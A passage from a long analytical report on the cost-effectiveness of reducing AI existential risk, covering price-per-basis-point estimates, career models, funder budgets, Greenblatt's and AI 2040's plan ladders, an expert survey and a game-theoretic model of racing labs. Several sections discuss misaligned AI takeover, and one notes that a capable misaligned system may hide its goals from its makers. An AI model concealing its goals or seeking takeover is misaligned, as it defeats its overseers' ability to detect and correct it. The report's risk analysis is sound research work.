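| $3 billion | NunoSempere, published 2026 | Largest project humanity could mount | Upper limit on willingness to pay |
| $3.5 billion | Khorton, 2021 | Living people times $5,000 | Willingness to pay |
| At most $10 billion | *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, 2021 | 1% of a 0.1% risk for $1 billion | Cautious guess |
| $20 billion | Cotra, 2021 | Comparison for pathogen research | Willingness to pay, not about AI |

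The last column has no measured effects because none exist. It also shows that the entries estimate different things, so averaging them makes little sense. SoGive took medians of a similar collection and suggested a range of $100 million to $5.17 billion, but because some entries were guesses about how much risk reduction money buys and others were statements of what a basis point of reduction is worth, the medians don't estimate either one.

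Averaging prices can mislead even within one estimate. NunoSempere ran the technical research estimate as a simulation, drawing each input at random many times. The median price was $27 million per basis point and the mean was $94 billion. For a simpler example, suppose $1 million is equally likely to remove one basis point or a thousandth of one. The price per basis point is then either $1 million or $1 billion, which averages about $500 million. But the expected reduction is about half a basis point, so a donor who makes many such grants pays about $2 million per basis point. Donors who rank grants by expected value should therefore average the reductions per dollar, which gives about $7 million per basis point in NunoSempere's simulation.

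### Estimates that copy one another

Of the several figures that look like independent support for Zhang's estimate, at least one is derived from it. *Cost effectiveness of operations management in high impact*, a 2022 analysis of how much administrative staff contribute, includes an estimate of the cost-effectiveness of the movement's spending on catastrophic risks. It used Zhang's figures of $1 billion and $100 million per basis point, or one and ten basis points per $1 billion, as the ends of a 90% range. It then fitted a skewed bell curve to that range and took the mean, 3.95 basis points per $1 billion, or about $250 million per basis point. That mean depends only on Zhang's two round numbers and the shape of the curve.

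A ranking of the ten richest people's donations then used the copied figure, 3.95, to credit Elon Musk with about four microprobabilities for donations to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk. The ranking's author admitted to spending about five seconds on the cost-effectiveness of each donation. According to NunoSempere, Thomas Kwa, another researcher, also worked backwards from Zhang's figure to estimate the value of everything in effective altruism.

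Answers in the same forum thread aren't independent either. Stein-Perlman's answer mentions Zhang's. People who belong to the same movement, read the same posts and know the same grantmakers can easily agree to within a factor of ten even if none of them has evidence.

NunoSempere's review reports that the default example in a model by the research group Rethink Priorities lowers existential risk by 0.6% at a cost of $8 billion to $20 billion. The review converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the correct range is $133 million to $333 million. Anyone who copies the review's range will think the example is about 80 times as cost-effective as it is.

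### What one more researcher achieves

Some of the most optimistic figures come from estimates of careers. A simple model supposes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number would be 100,000, and that this ideal workforce would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having nobody. The reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so every doubling removes the same amount, about 1.2 points. One more researcher then removes

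0.20 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.0000496,

or just under 50 microprobabilities (the published figure is 49). This is half a basis point for one career. The next table changes the inputs to see which of them matter.

| Inputs | Microprobabilities per added researcher |
|---|---|
| Original | 49.6 |
| Ideal workforce of 10,000 | 62.0 |
| Ideal workforce of 1,000,000 | 41.3 |
| Current workforce of 1,100 | 15.8 |
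| Current workforce of 10,000 | 1.7 |
| Ideal workforce removes 2 points | 5.0 |
| Ideal workforce removes 0.2 points | 0.5 |
| Current workforce of 1,100, ideal removes 2 points | 1.6 |

Making the ideal size of the field a hundred times larger lowers the estimate by only a third. The current size matters much more, but people can roughly count it. A 2025 count found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, while NunoSempere allows for up to 10,000 if one includes everybody whose research is relevant. The estimate is also directly proportional to the 20 points, a figure that the model's author chose and that nobody can measure.

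The 20 points also assume a high baseline, and the author says the model is for people who put the existential risk from AI above 20%. Someone who puts it at 3% can put in at most three points instead of 20, which lowers the result to at most 7 microprobabilities with a workforce of 350, or 2.4 with 1,100.

The logarithmic formula also implies, oddly, that the first 350 researchers have already lowered the risk by ten percentage points, and that the second person to enter the field alone lowered it by 1.2 points. A reader who doubts these figures has the same reason to doubt the figure for the 351st person, which comes from the same curve.

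The author offers two other versions. If expanding the field to 10,000 researchers reduces risk linearly by ten percentage points, each added researcher removes about 10 microprobabilities. If the existing 350 have already removed ten points, and a tenth of them achieved nine tenths of that reduction, the average researcher removed 286 microprobabilities and the median one 31. An average over existing researchers is also a poor guide to the effect of adding one more. The author notes that in every version an extra professional removes at least one microprobability. But every version rests on the assumption that AI safety work can remove ten or twenty points, so their agreement adds no evidence.

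In the original model, reducing risk by a basis point costs only about $1 million if a career lasts five years and costs $100,000 a year, both within the ranges NunoSempere uses. A commenter on SoGive guessed the same price for campaigns to slow AI down. Changing the model's workforce to 1,100 and its ideal reduction to 2 points raises the price to $32 million.

A calculator published in 2026 for students considering the field gives a far smaller effect. It starts from a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and assumes that each doubling of all past research lowers that risk by 5% of its value. A student who graduates in 2029 would have 3.6 years to work before human-level AI is expected but, as a beginner, would do only as much as an average researcher does in 1.7 years. By then the whole field will have done about 15,000 researcher-years of work. The calculator then multiplies the result by 0.3,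 because somebody else might have done the job nearly as well. These rounded inputs give about 0.02 microprobabilities, over 2,000 times less than the older model. The calculator still estimates that the career is as valuable as $13.6 million in donations to the best global health charities, mainly because it counts about 90 billion present and future people.

The 0.75% was a mistake. The calculator's creator had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but one of its members pointed out in May 2026 that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The creator had used an AI model to look for sources and couldn't say where 0.75% had come from. Using 25% raises the student's effect 33-fold, to about 0.6 microprobabilities.

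After this correction, the two models give nearly the same risk reduction per doubling of the field, 1.25 percentage points (5% of 25%) in the calculator and 1.2 in the older model. The remaining gap, a factor of about 80, comes entirely from how much they assume one person adds. The older model adds one worker to 350, while the calculator adds 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 and then discounts for replacement. The calculator's approach seems more realistic for a beginner, though someone with rare skills may be much harder to replace. Neither model's figure for the effect of a doubling is based on evidence. The calculator's 5% comes from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%.

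NunoSempere's estimate for technical research shows the same weakness more clearly. The cost per person varies about twofold, the length of a career just over twofold and the size of the community 33-fold, while the risk removed by the whole community varies 200-fold, from 0.01% to 2%. NunoSempere justifies these bounds by saying that the reduction is not completely insignificant and is definitely lower than 5%.

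### What $10 billion would buy

A budget of $10 billion is now conceivable. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors hold perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets at current valuations, and considers spending about 10% of them a year plausible, though very uncertain. If the price of a basis point of risk reduction stayed constant, $10 billion would have these effects.

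| Price per basis point | Reduction for $10 billion |
|---|---|
| $1 million (original career model) | 100 points |
| $5.4 million (NunoSempere's target) | 18.5 points |
| $27 million (NunoSempere's median for technical research) | 3.7 points |
| $120 million (Impact List) | 0.8 points |
| $1 billion (Zhang's upper threshold) | 0.1 points |
| $10 billion (*The Case for Strong Longtermism*) | 0.01 points |

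The risk reduction in the top row is impossible if the probability of catastrophe is below 100%. It also contradicts the model it comes from, in which even 100,000 researchers reduce the risk by only 20 percentage points. At $500,000 a career, $10 billion pays for 20,000 more people, who reduce the risk by 7.1 percentage points on the model's logarithmic curve. The cost per basis point rises from $1 million for the first person to $59 million for the last, and averages $14 million. Applying the first person's cost to the whole budget would overstate the effect by a factor of 14.

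Even that curve is optimistic, because it assumes the 20,000th recruit is as able as the first. The Counterfactual, in an essay on how to spend the new fortunes, argues that expanding existing fellowships and research groups won't be enough. Large sums may need new kinds of projects, and nobody has tried to estimate what those would cost. A very large budget could sometimes reduce risk more per dollar than a small one, for instance by paying for a facility that is useless until it is finished, but none of the models above allows for this.

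The price of a basis point also depends on the total risk. At $5.4 million per basis point, $1.6 billion, or a few years of ordinary giving, would eliminate a 3% risk, which is hard to believe. Greaves and MacAskill's reasoning avoids this problem by making the reduction proportional to the risk. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, a basis point costs $10 billion when the risk is 0.1%, $200 million when it is 5%, and $50 million when it is 20%. Two donors who agree on the share of the risk that research removes can therefore quote prices that differ 200-fold. Many of the low prices in the literature come from people who assume a high risk, so the price would be higher for readers who assume a lower one.

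### The chance of doing harm

People who put a price on each basis point of risk reduction normally assume that the money helps. Critics of the student calculator objected that it leaves out the possibility that the money raises the risk. One argued that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so hastened its development. Another thought that even worthless research does harm because it distracts people and encourages false hope.

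Allowing for possible harm lowers the estimated benefit only modestly if harm is unlikely and no larger than the benefit. The calculator's creator considered a 90% chance that doubling the field lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which gives an expected reduction of 8% instead of 10%. Rethink Priorities' default settings for a small AI safety project are more pessimistic, with a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 30% chance that it is bad. If good and bad effects are equal in size, the expected benefit is 43% lower than for a project with the same chance of helping and no chance of harm.

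If a grant has a 10% chance of doing harm and otherwise does good, its expected benefit disappears when the harm would be nine times as large as the good. That is unlikely for a paper on how neural networks work, but quite possible for a grant that helps a new AI company get started or draws investors' attention to the technology. In a discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from Coefficient Giving in May 2026, one commenter said that the funder's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Nobody has estimated that grant's effect in basis points, and it could have raised or lowered the risk, but it would still be a mistake to assume that it reduced risk as cheaply as a fellowship for doctoral students.

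The price per basis point of risk reduction goes to infinity as a grant's expected effect approaches zero, and it is meaningless for a harmful grant. Donors should therefore estimate basis points of risk reduction per million dollars, which can be negative, and convert to a price only if they are confident that the grant reduces risk.

### What the large funders publish

In September 2025 the journalist and filmmaker Michaël Trazzi asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) whether anyone publishes figures such as how much $10 million for a given organisation would reduce the risk of extinction. (GiveWell publishes detailed estimates of what global health charities achieve.) The answer in the replies was no. The researcher Michael Dickens explained that anyone could make such an estimate, but it would depend on invented inputs that readers would disagree about, and changing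 those inputs would radically change the result. He still wanted more people to try.

Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and used to work at GiveWell, pointed out that GiveWell relies on studies that can take eight years, longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. A line of AI research can go out of fashion before a study that long is finished. GiveWell has argued since 2011 that donors should adjust estimates based on guesses a long way towards what they would expect of an ordinary charity. On that view, a very low estimated cost per basis point of risk reduction is partly a sign of error in the estimate.

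Some funders make cost-effectiveness estimates in private. A staff member of Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who give over $100,000 a year to AI safety, told Trazzi that its advisers use them. Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund thought that Longview and Open Philanthropy had little reason to publish theirs, since they would get money either way and criticism is awkward in such a close-knit field. By April 2026 Chen had co-written a public analysis of AI safety channels on YouTube, but Manifund had no similar analyses planned.

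Coefficient Giving has published how much it spends but not how much risk it expects that spending to remove. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building as $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026. The largest grant, $160 million, went to a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. In the comments on this recruitment appeal, a staff member wrote that some good organisations don't receive extra money because the grants would fall below the funder's "ROI bar", its minimum return on investment. The funder has not publicly stated that bar in basis points or any other unit.

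*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists expected giving by the main funders that adds up to about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. That year's giving would lower the risk by 15 basis points at Impact List's price, by less than two at $1 billion per basis point, and by more than 300 at NunoSempere's target price.

Money may also be the wrong input to measure. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its impact, and its recruiters expect a new grantmaker to move over $30 million in the first year. At $120 million per basis point, $30 million would reduce risk by 25 microprobabilities. But the recruiters also say that without the new employee the money would usually sit in an account for another year, so the employee's impact is only the benefit of spending it sooner. If an outside donor gives another $1 million to a fund in that position, it may just add to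 the unspent money. The same donation could do more at an organisation that wants to depend less on its largest funder, or that is still waiting for someone to review its application.

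## Who makes the decisive choices, and expert estimates of the risk when each acts

The fewer frontier labs there are, the more each one can change the total risk. In the earlier example, three equal labs posed a total risk of 75%, and making the first one safe removed about 15 percentage points. If five equal labs posed the same total risk, making one safe would remove 8 points. With ten labs, it would remove less than 4.

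### How many labs, and how many people

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, estimated that five to ten US firms produce the most sophisticated AI systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A video that 80,000 Hours made the same year named only three serious contenders in the English-speaking world (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), along with the Chinese company DeepSeek. The narrator estimated that a contender would need about a tenth of the world's supply of the most advanced chips, which would limit the number of such labs worldwide to at most ten. An August 2026 worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* assumes three frontier companies.

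How many labs matter depends on the danger. Only the two or three leading labs set the pace of AI development. But if one careless lab is enough to cause a catastrophe, every firm that could build a sufficiently dangerous model matters, including those that build one a year after the leaders.

A leading lab can slow down only until a rival overtakes it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes a strategy for a responsible company in the lead, assumes, for planning purposes, that a rival would need one to twelve months to do so. With twelve months, the lab could stop for most of a year to study a suspicious model, but with one month it would barely have time to repeat its tests.

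The supply of hardware is even more concentrated. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that only a few companies, for example Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories, such as those of TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can make them. A single Dutch company makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project. A government that wanted to restrain AI would therefore have to deal with only a few suppliers and with data centres that are easy to spot.

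Inside a lab, the decision to stop may rest with very few people. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from Kokotajlo's group, a committee of ten company executives and government representatives must decide whether to freeze a model that may be working against its makers. The executives object that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is only two months behind. The strategists behind the roadmap expect real chief executives to resist falling behind in much the same way.

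OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments must set the rules. Until a government does so, labs will continue to decide the pace.

### What weakens a lab's hold

A lab can stop its own training runs, but it has much less control over what other people do with the results. Competitors can distill a stronger model by training their own on its outputs. Spies can steal the algorithms used to train a model, or its weights, the numbers that allow anyone with enough chips to run it. Keeping a model private makes distillation harder but doesn't protect it from theft. If a follower catches up by either route and publishes its own weights, nobody can recall them.

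Copying also gives the leader some influence over its rivals' speed. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The roadmap adds that if a rival advances mainly by copying, the leader can slow down early and keep almost all of its lead. A lab with poor security may therefore have considerable power over when a dangerous capability first appears, even if it has little power to stop others from obtaining it.

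A lab's executives make the decisive choices only as long as their government lets them. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with little preparation. It could also go much further, as in one of the scenarios below, where the president merges the main labs' staff, chips and algorithms into a single national project.

### Greenblatt's five plans

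The best-known attempt to estimate the risk according to who acts is *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which ranks five plans by the political will each requires. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came second among 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI developments in 2025. That record is a reason to take his estimates seriously, though a contest about one year's events can't test skill at estimating the chance of losing control of AI.

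- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures one to three years for a concentrated safety effort.
- **Plan C:** The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment, which means an AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend.
- **Plan D:** The company as a whole makes little effort, but a small internal team works on the problem with limited computing power.
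- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. That is a difference of 68 percentage points, or an average of 17 points for each of the four steps from Plan A to Plan E. AI takeover is close to this report's definition of AI catastrophe but excludes extinction caused by people misusing AI.

Despite the low risk under Plan A, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Even a very effective plan may not be worth much of a person's time if they can do little to make it more likely.

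Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, uses nearly the same ladder and also considers Plans C and D the most likely and Plan A the least. But Marsh wants the US government to prepare for Plans A and B, for instance by creating a registry of AI chips. This is partly because Marsh is writing for a different audience. A researcher at a lab can improve what happens under Plan C or D, while a member of Congress can do more to make Plan A possible.

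### The estimates behind AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that recommends a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Greenblatt is one of its six authors. Another, Eli Lifland, estimated how each of several plans would turn out if somebody attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto (2026) reports these estimates in *What Is AI 2040?*, along with the odds that five of the authors gave each plan of happening. The plans' letters roughly match Greenblatt's, but Plan B now involves sabotaging Chinese AI projects, and a new Plan C+ adds domestic regulation.

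| Plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Risk of misaligned takeover | Authors' odds of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown with open research | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI projects and spends the longer lead on safety | About 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows the labs by at least two months | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
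| C | The leading lab slows down by at least a month without regulation | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Labs race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

In this table, takeoff is the period from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. Elsewhere, this report uses a slightly different end point.

Combining the last two columns gives a rough overall risk of about 61%, taking the midpoint of each range as the plan's probability and leaving out other outcomes such as an indefinite halt. Other probabilities within the ranges give between 56% and 67%. This mixes Lifland's risks with odds from five people, so it isn't any one person's forecast, but it shows that the comparison starts from a high baseline.

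By Lifland's figures, moving from Plan D to Plan C removes 15 percentage points of risk, and moving to Plan C+ instead removes 20. The largest single step is from Plan B to Plan A, which removes 22 points. Moving from Plan D to Plan A removes 47.

Many people can make a plan slightly more likely, though nobody can simply select one. If a diplomat's work moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall risk would fall by 1% of the 47-point difference in risk between them, or 47 basis points. The same shift from D to C+ would reduce the risk by 20 basis points. At Impact List's price of $120 million per basis point, a donor would have to spend $5.6 billion on AI safety to match the diplomat's shift to Plan A.

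These calculations depend on the 75% risk that Lifland assigns to a race. Someone who puts that risk at 5%, but agrees with Lifland that Plan A would remove about 63% of it, would estimate that the diplomat's work lowers the risk by about 3 basis points. By comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of mass death differed by only eight percentage points between slow and rapid AI progress.

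Lifland also estimated that safety researchers would do 200 years of work in total under Plan D and a million years under Plan A, which is 5,000 times as much, or about 12 doublings. If research alone accounted for the 47-point gap, each doubling would lower the risk by 3.8 points, about three times the figure in the previous section's career models. But Plan A also brings more time and outside scrutiny, which could explain some of the gap, and both figures are guesses.

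### Where the forecasters disagree

The people who worked on the scenario disagree widely about the risk, which a single column of estimates doesn't show. For the scenario's version of Plan C, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, put the risk of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70%. Lifland and Romeo Dean said about 50%, Brendan Halstead about a third, and Greenblatt about 20%. For Plan D, the estimates range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo).

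Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree widely about how dangerous each plan is, but much less about the difference between the two plans. Kokotajlo estimates that moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, and Greenblatt estimates 25. As a share of the risk under Plan D, the leading lab's caution removes less than a quarter by Kokotajlo's estimates and more than half by Greenblatt's.

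Their disagreement is mostly about how much anyone can achieve in a few months. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that failures in a capable AI may stay hidden until it is too late, because a misaligned system that understands its situation can conceal its goals. Engineers then can't rely on finding a fault, fixing it and trying again. AI methods may also change several times before superintelligence, and each change could force a lab to stop and redo earlier work. If that is right, a short pause lets researchers fix only the problems they can see. Greenblatt's much lower figure for Plan C makes sense only if a well-prepared lab can solve most of the problem in a few months of hard work.

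This affects which move between plans looks most valuable. Combining Greenblatt's 2026 figures for Plans C and D with the 2025 figures for A and E gives a risk of 75% under Plan E, 45% under D, 20% under C and 7% under A. Moving from E to D would then lower the risk by 30 percentage points and moving from D to C by another 25, leaving only 13 for moving from C to A. On these numbers, most of the benefit comes from modest effort inside companies. Lifland puts the risk at 60% even under Plan C, and on his estimates more than half of the improvement between D and A still comes from going beyond C+.

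The combined ladder is only suggestive, because the definitions changed between 2025 and 2026. The 2026 estimates of the risk under Plan A range from 19% to 30%, so even the lowest is well above the 7% that Greenblatt gave a similar plan in 2025. This may be partly because Lifland's comparison includes botched attempts at each plan. Speaking in July 2026, Kokotajlo cited a risk of about 15% for "total catastrophe" under Plan A, which is below the range his own team published. The sources also disagree on how likely the plan is. The published range is 3% to 15%, while 80,000 Hours reports 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it".

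Marsh wrote that existential risks from AI or human takeover are "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B. Taken literally, this means the risk under Plan A is no lower than half the risk under Plan B. Marsh presumably meant that Plan A would cut the risk by at least half, which is close to Lifland's estimates of 28% under Plan A and 50% under Plan B.

Lifland calls the figures rough best guesses and says he is very much not confident in their precise values, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. It seems right to rely on the ranking more than on the sizes of the gaps, because the authors agree on it much more. The estimates are too imprecise to support an argument that needs a gap of exactly 20 points.

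The agreement on the ranking is weak evidence, though, because Greenblatt's ladder, Marsh's essay, the roadmap and *AI 2040* come from a few people who work together and share a vocabulary. They also all assume that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, which many critics reject. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those who, like him, don't. Anyone on Lee's side would put the risk under every plan close to zero, and would therefore see smaller differences between the plans.

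Other critics think the figures are too optimistic. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people doing alignment research with AI help are likely to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the plan's best chance of success is to produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop AI development completely.

### What a larger panel thinks

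Saeri and colleagues surveyed a much broader group of 272 experts and asked them two questions that bear on who can change the risk. One was who is responsible for dealing with AI risks. Developers and governments ranked highest, both with a median rating of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale for most of the 24 kinds of risk, while members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3.

These ratings are a weaker measure of influence than they seem, because the researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of an actor's duty to lead, its ability to help, and how far it contributes to the harm. They asked for a single rating, which they acknowledge doesn't distinguish who could act, who should act, and whose action would be decisive. An expert could give a government a 5 because it ought to protect its citizens, while believing that no law it passes would change what a foreign lab does.

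The suppliers of hardware show the difference. The panel gave companies that provide computing power, cloud services and data comparatively little responsibility. Yet if the chip supply really does depend on a handful of firms, some of them could do more to stop a dangerous project than most governments. (The category is very broad. A chip supplier and a company that sells text for training both belong to it.)

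The experts also estimated the probability of catastrophe within five years in two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no further measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Kind of risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
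| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

For these five risks, affordable measures remove about 40% to 60% of the danger, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Lifland estimates that even domestic regulation under Plan C+ removes only about 27% of the risk from a race, so the panel might seem more hopeful than Lifland about ordinary policy.

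But the panel's threshold for catastrophe is far lower. Losses of $100 billion are enough, and a bad cyberattack could cause them without threatening anyone's control of AI. Better security and faster emergency responses could prevent many such disasters while doing little about a superhuman system that hides its intentions. The misalignment row is the closest to Lifland's subject, but even there, most of the catastrophes the experts had in mind may have been ones humanity would survive.

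The reductions are also hard to interpret. The researchers deliberately described the mitigations in one sentence, so one expert may have pictured mandatory testing and another a few voluntary standards. The largest reductions were mostly in the risks that started highest, and the study doesn't show whether experts thought those risks were easier to reduce or just had more room to lower their estimates. The researchers didn't ask which measures would work. The scenario also has governments and organisations all acting together, so the estimates don't show what any one of them would achieve.

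### Why the gap between two plans isn't one actor's effect

Choosing Plan A over Plan D would probably cut the risk by less than the 47 points that separate them on the ladder, because some of that gap likely reflects other differences between the worlds in which each plan happens. A world where a president can get Plan A adopted may have more competent governments, a better-informed public and warmer relations between great powers than one where everybody races. These differences would lower the risk even without an agreement.

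Suppose, for illustration, that governments are equally likely to be capable or weak, and that an international agreement lowers the risk of AI catastrophe by 20 percentage points in either case.

| | Risk with an agreement | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|
| Capable governments | 20% | 40% |
| Weak governments | 60% | 80% |

Capable governments reach an agreement 40% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time, so most agreements occur in worlds with capable governments. The average risk is 28% with an agreement and 64% without one, but the agreement itself accounts for only 20 points of that 36-point gap. Even if a forecaster estimates both averages correctly, readers who treat the difference as the effect of signing will overestimate that effect.

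The bias can also make an agreement look less effective than it is. Political will sometimes appears because things are going badly, for instance after an AI system causes a frightening accident. Suppose the two rows describe worlds where AI is easy or hard to control, and that fear produces an agreement in 10% of the easy worlds and 40% of the hard ones. The average risk is then 52% with an agreement and 56% without. An agreement that lowers the risk by 20 percentage points would appear to lower it by only four.

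Lifland reduces this problem by asking what would follow if somebody attempted each plan from early 2029. That question gets closer to the plan's effect than asking how risky the world is when there is plenty of political will. But a forecaster still has to imagine who would make the attempt, and a president who would pursue a treaty might also appoint better officials to carry it out.

The takeoff times are slight evidence for this. Takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer under Plan C than under Plan D, but the risk is 15 points lower. Moving from C to C+ adds almost five months and lowers the risk by only 5 points. The extra weeks under Plan C might be unusually valuable, because a lab would spend them when its AI systems are most useful for safety research. But the roadmap's Plan C also assumes a different sort of leading company, whose management will make very large sacrifices to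 prevent a takeover, including pausing for several months. Some of the 15-point difference probably comes from having such a company in the lead, which would lower the risk even if it never paused.

A careful company can't put itself in the lead at the decisive moment just by resolving to be careful. If it has a one-in-three chance of being in the lead then, and its caution makes no difference otherwise, its commitment to slow down would reduce the probability of catastrophe by at most 5 percentage points.

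Some plans also require several actors to cooperate. Plan A needs both the American and the Chinese government. If either refused and the United States fell back on Plan C, the risk would rise from 28% to 60%. Each government can therefore claim that its consent lowers the risk by 32 points. The two claims add up to 64 points, twice the reduction the agreement achieves, just as Alice and Bob could each claim full credit for their joint project.

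At the lowest step of the ladder, Greenblatt's combined figures put takeover risk 30 points lower in a world where the leading lab has a small, poorly supported safety team than in a world with almost no effort at all. The team can't take all the credit for that difference, because a company that gives such a team even a little computing power already has managers who take the danger somewhat seriously, and the 30 points include whatever else those managers do. If a team of 30 did deserve all the credit, each member would remove a full percentage point of risk, or 10,000 microprobabilities, which is about 200 times the most optimistic of the earlier estimates for an added safety researcher. A few well-placed people may well matter far more than the average researcher, but these figures don't show how much more.

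## What one frontier lab can change by slowing down or spending more on safety

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57% if one of three racing labs almost stops its capability research, and to 6% if all three do. Gan took the main inputs, including the 75%, from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the results are not independent evidence for the forecasts in the previous section. But unlike the forecasters, who gave only their conclusions, Gan sets out every step, so a reader who rejects an input can work out how the results would change.

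The model is part of a long line of economic work on patent races. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early AI version showing how the value of being first can weaken developers' incentives to be safe. Gan adds a timetable for the takeoff period and calculates how much each reason for hurrying adds to the risk.

### How a lab's speed affects the danger

At full speed, each lab in the model uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so the labs make half of their progress in the last three months. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those three months.

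A lab that halves its research share finishes in 22.1 months, not 36. This is partly because Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of research, and partly because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces every later danger. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S),

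where F is the level of capability, h is the monthly danger of having a model of that level in use, and k is the danger of training a stronger one. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S. That cuts the hazard at each later level to e^(−1.03), or 36% of what it would have been.

Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the value of a month, V. At full speed, the extra learning lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026. V is the difference, about 0.083 when calculated from the unrounded figures, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month. If all three labs arrived one month later, the risk would fall from 75% to about 73%.

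The results of Gan's model depend heavily on how fast safety knowledge grows, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project judged that outside risk assessments combined with a government cap on risk would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause and set the growth rate of safety knowledge to match. The model therefore can't show that slowing down helps, because Gan assumed that it does when setting the rate.

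### Why competing labs go so fast

Every lab that survives the takeoff period has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership, which Gan sets at three times B. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival to the prize by e^κ, with κ = 0.075. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals therefore has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three arrive together. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all of them.

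Now suppose one of N equal labs considers arriving a month earlier.

1. The danger from its own system rises. Because that system carries only one Nth of the industry's hazard, the total rises by V/N, and the lab's expected payoff falls by the same fraction.
2. The lab gets its payoff a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r. Gan uses 0.25%, or 3% a year.
3. The lab's chance of winning the prize rises, with three labs from 33.3% to about 35%. As a fraction of what the lab already expects to receive, this gain is κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π/(Π + NB). Here π is one half and the gain is 2.5%.
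4. The lab keeps speeding up until the cost in step 1 equals the gains in steps 2 and 3. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

With three labs, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%, so a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 8.25%. A common rule binds every lab at once, so no lab gains or loses a head start, and the labs together bear all the danger. The condition is then just V = r, and the labs accept any month of delay that lowers the hazard by at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

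The 8.3% rests on Gan's assumption that racing labs put half their computing power into research, not on a measurement of competitive pressure. Gan calculated the value of a month at that speed, then chose κ so that the labs would stop at that share. If labs also hurry for other reasons, for example because each lab's leaders trust only themselves with the technology, the formula includes their effect in the prize.

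Labs race in this model because they compete for the prize and because each takes into account only a third of the danger it creates. Removing either cause slows them a lot.

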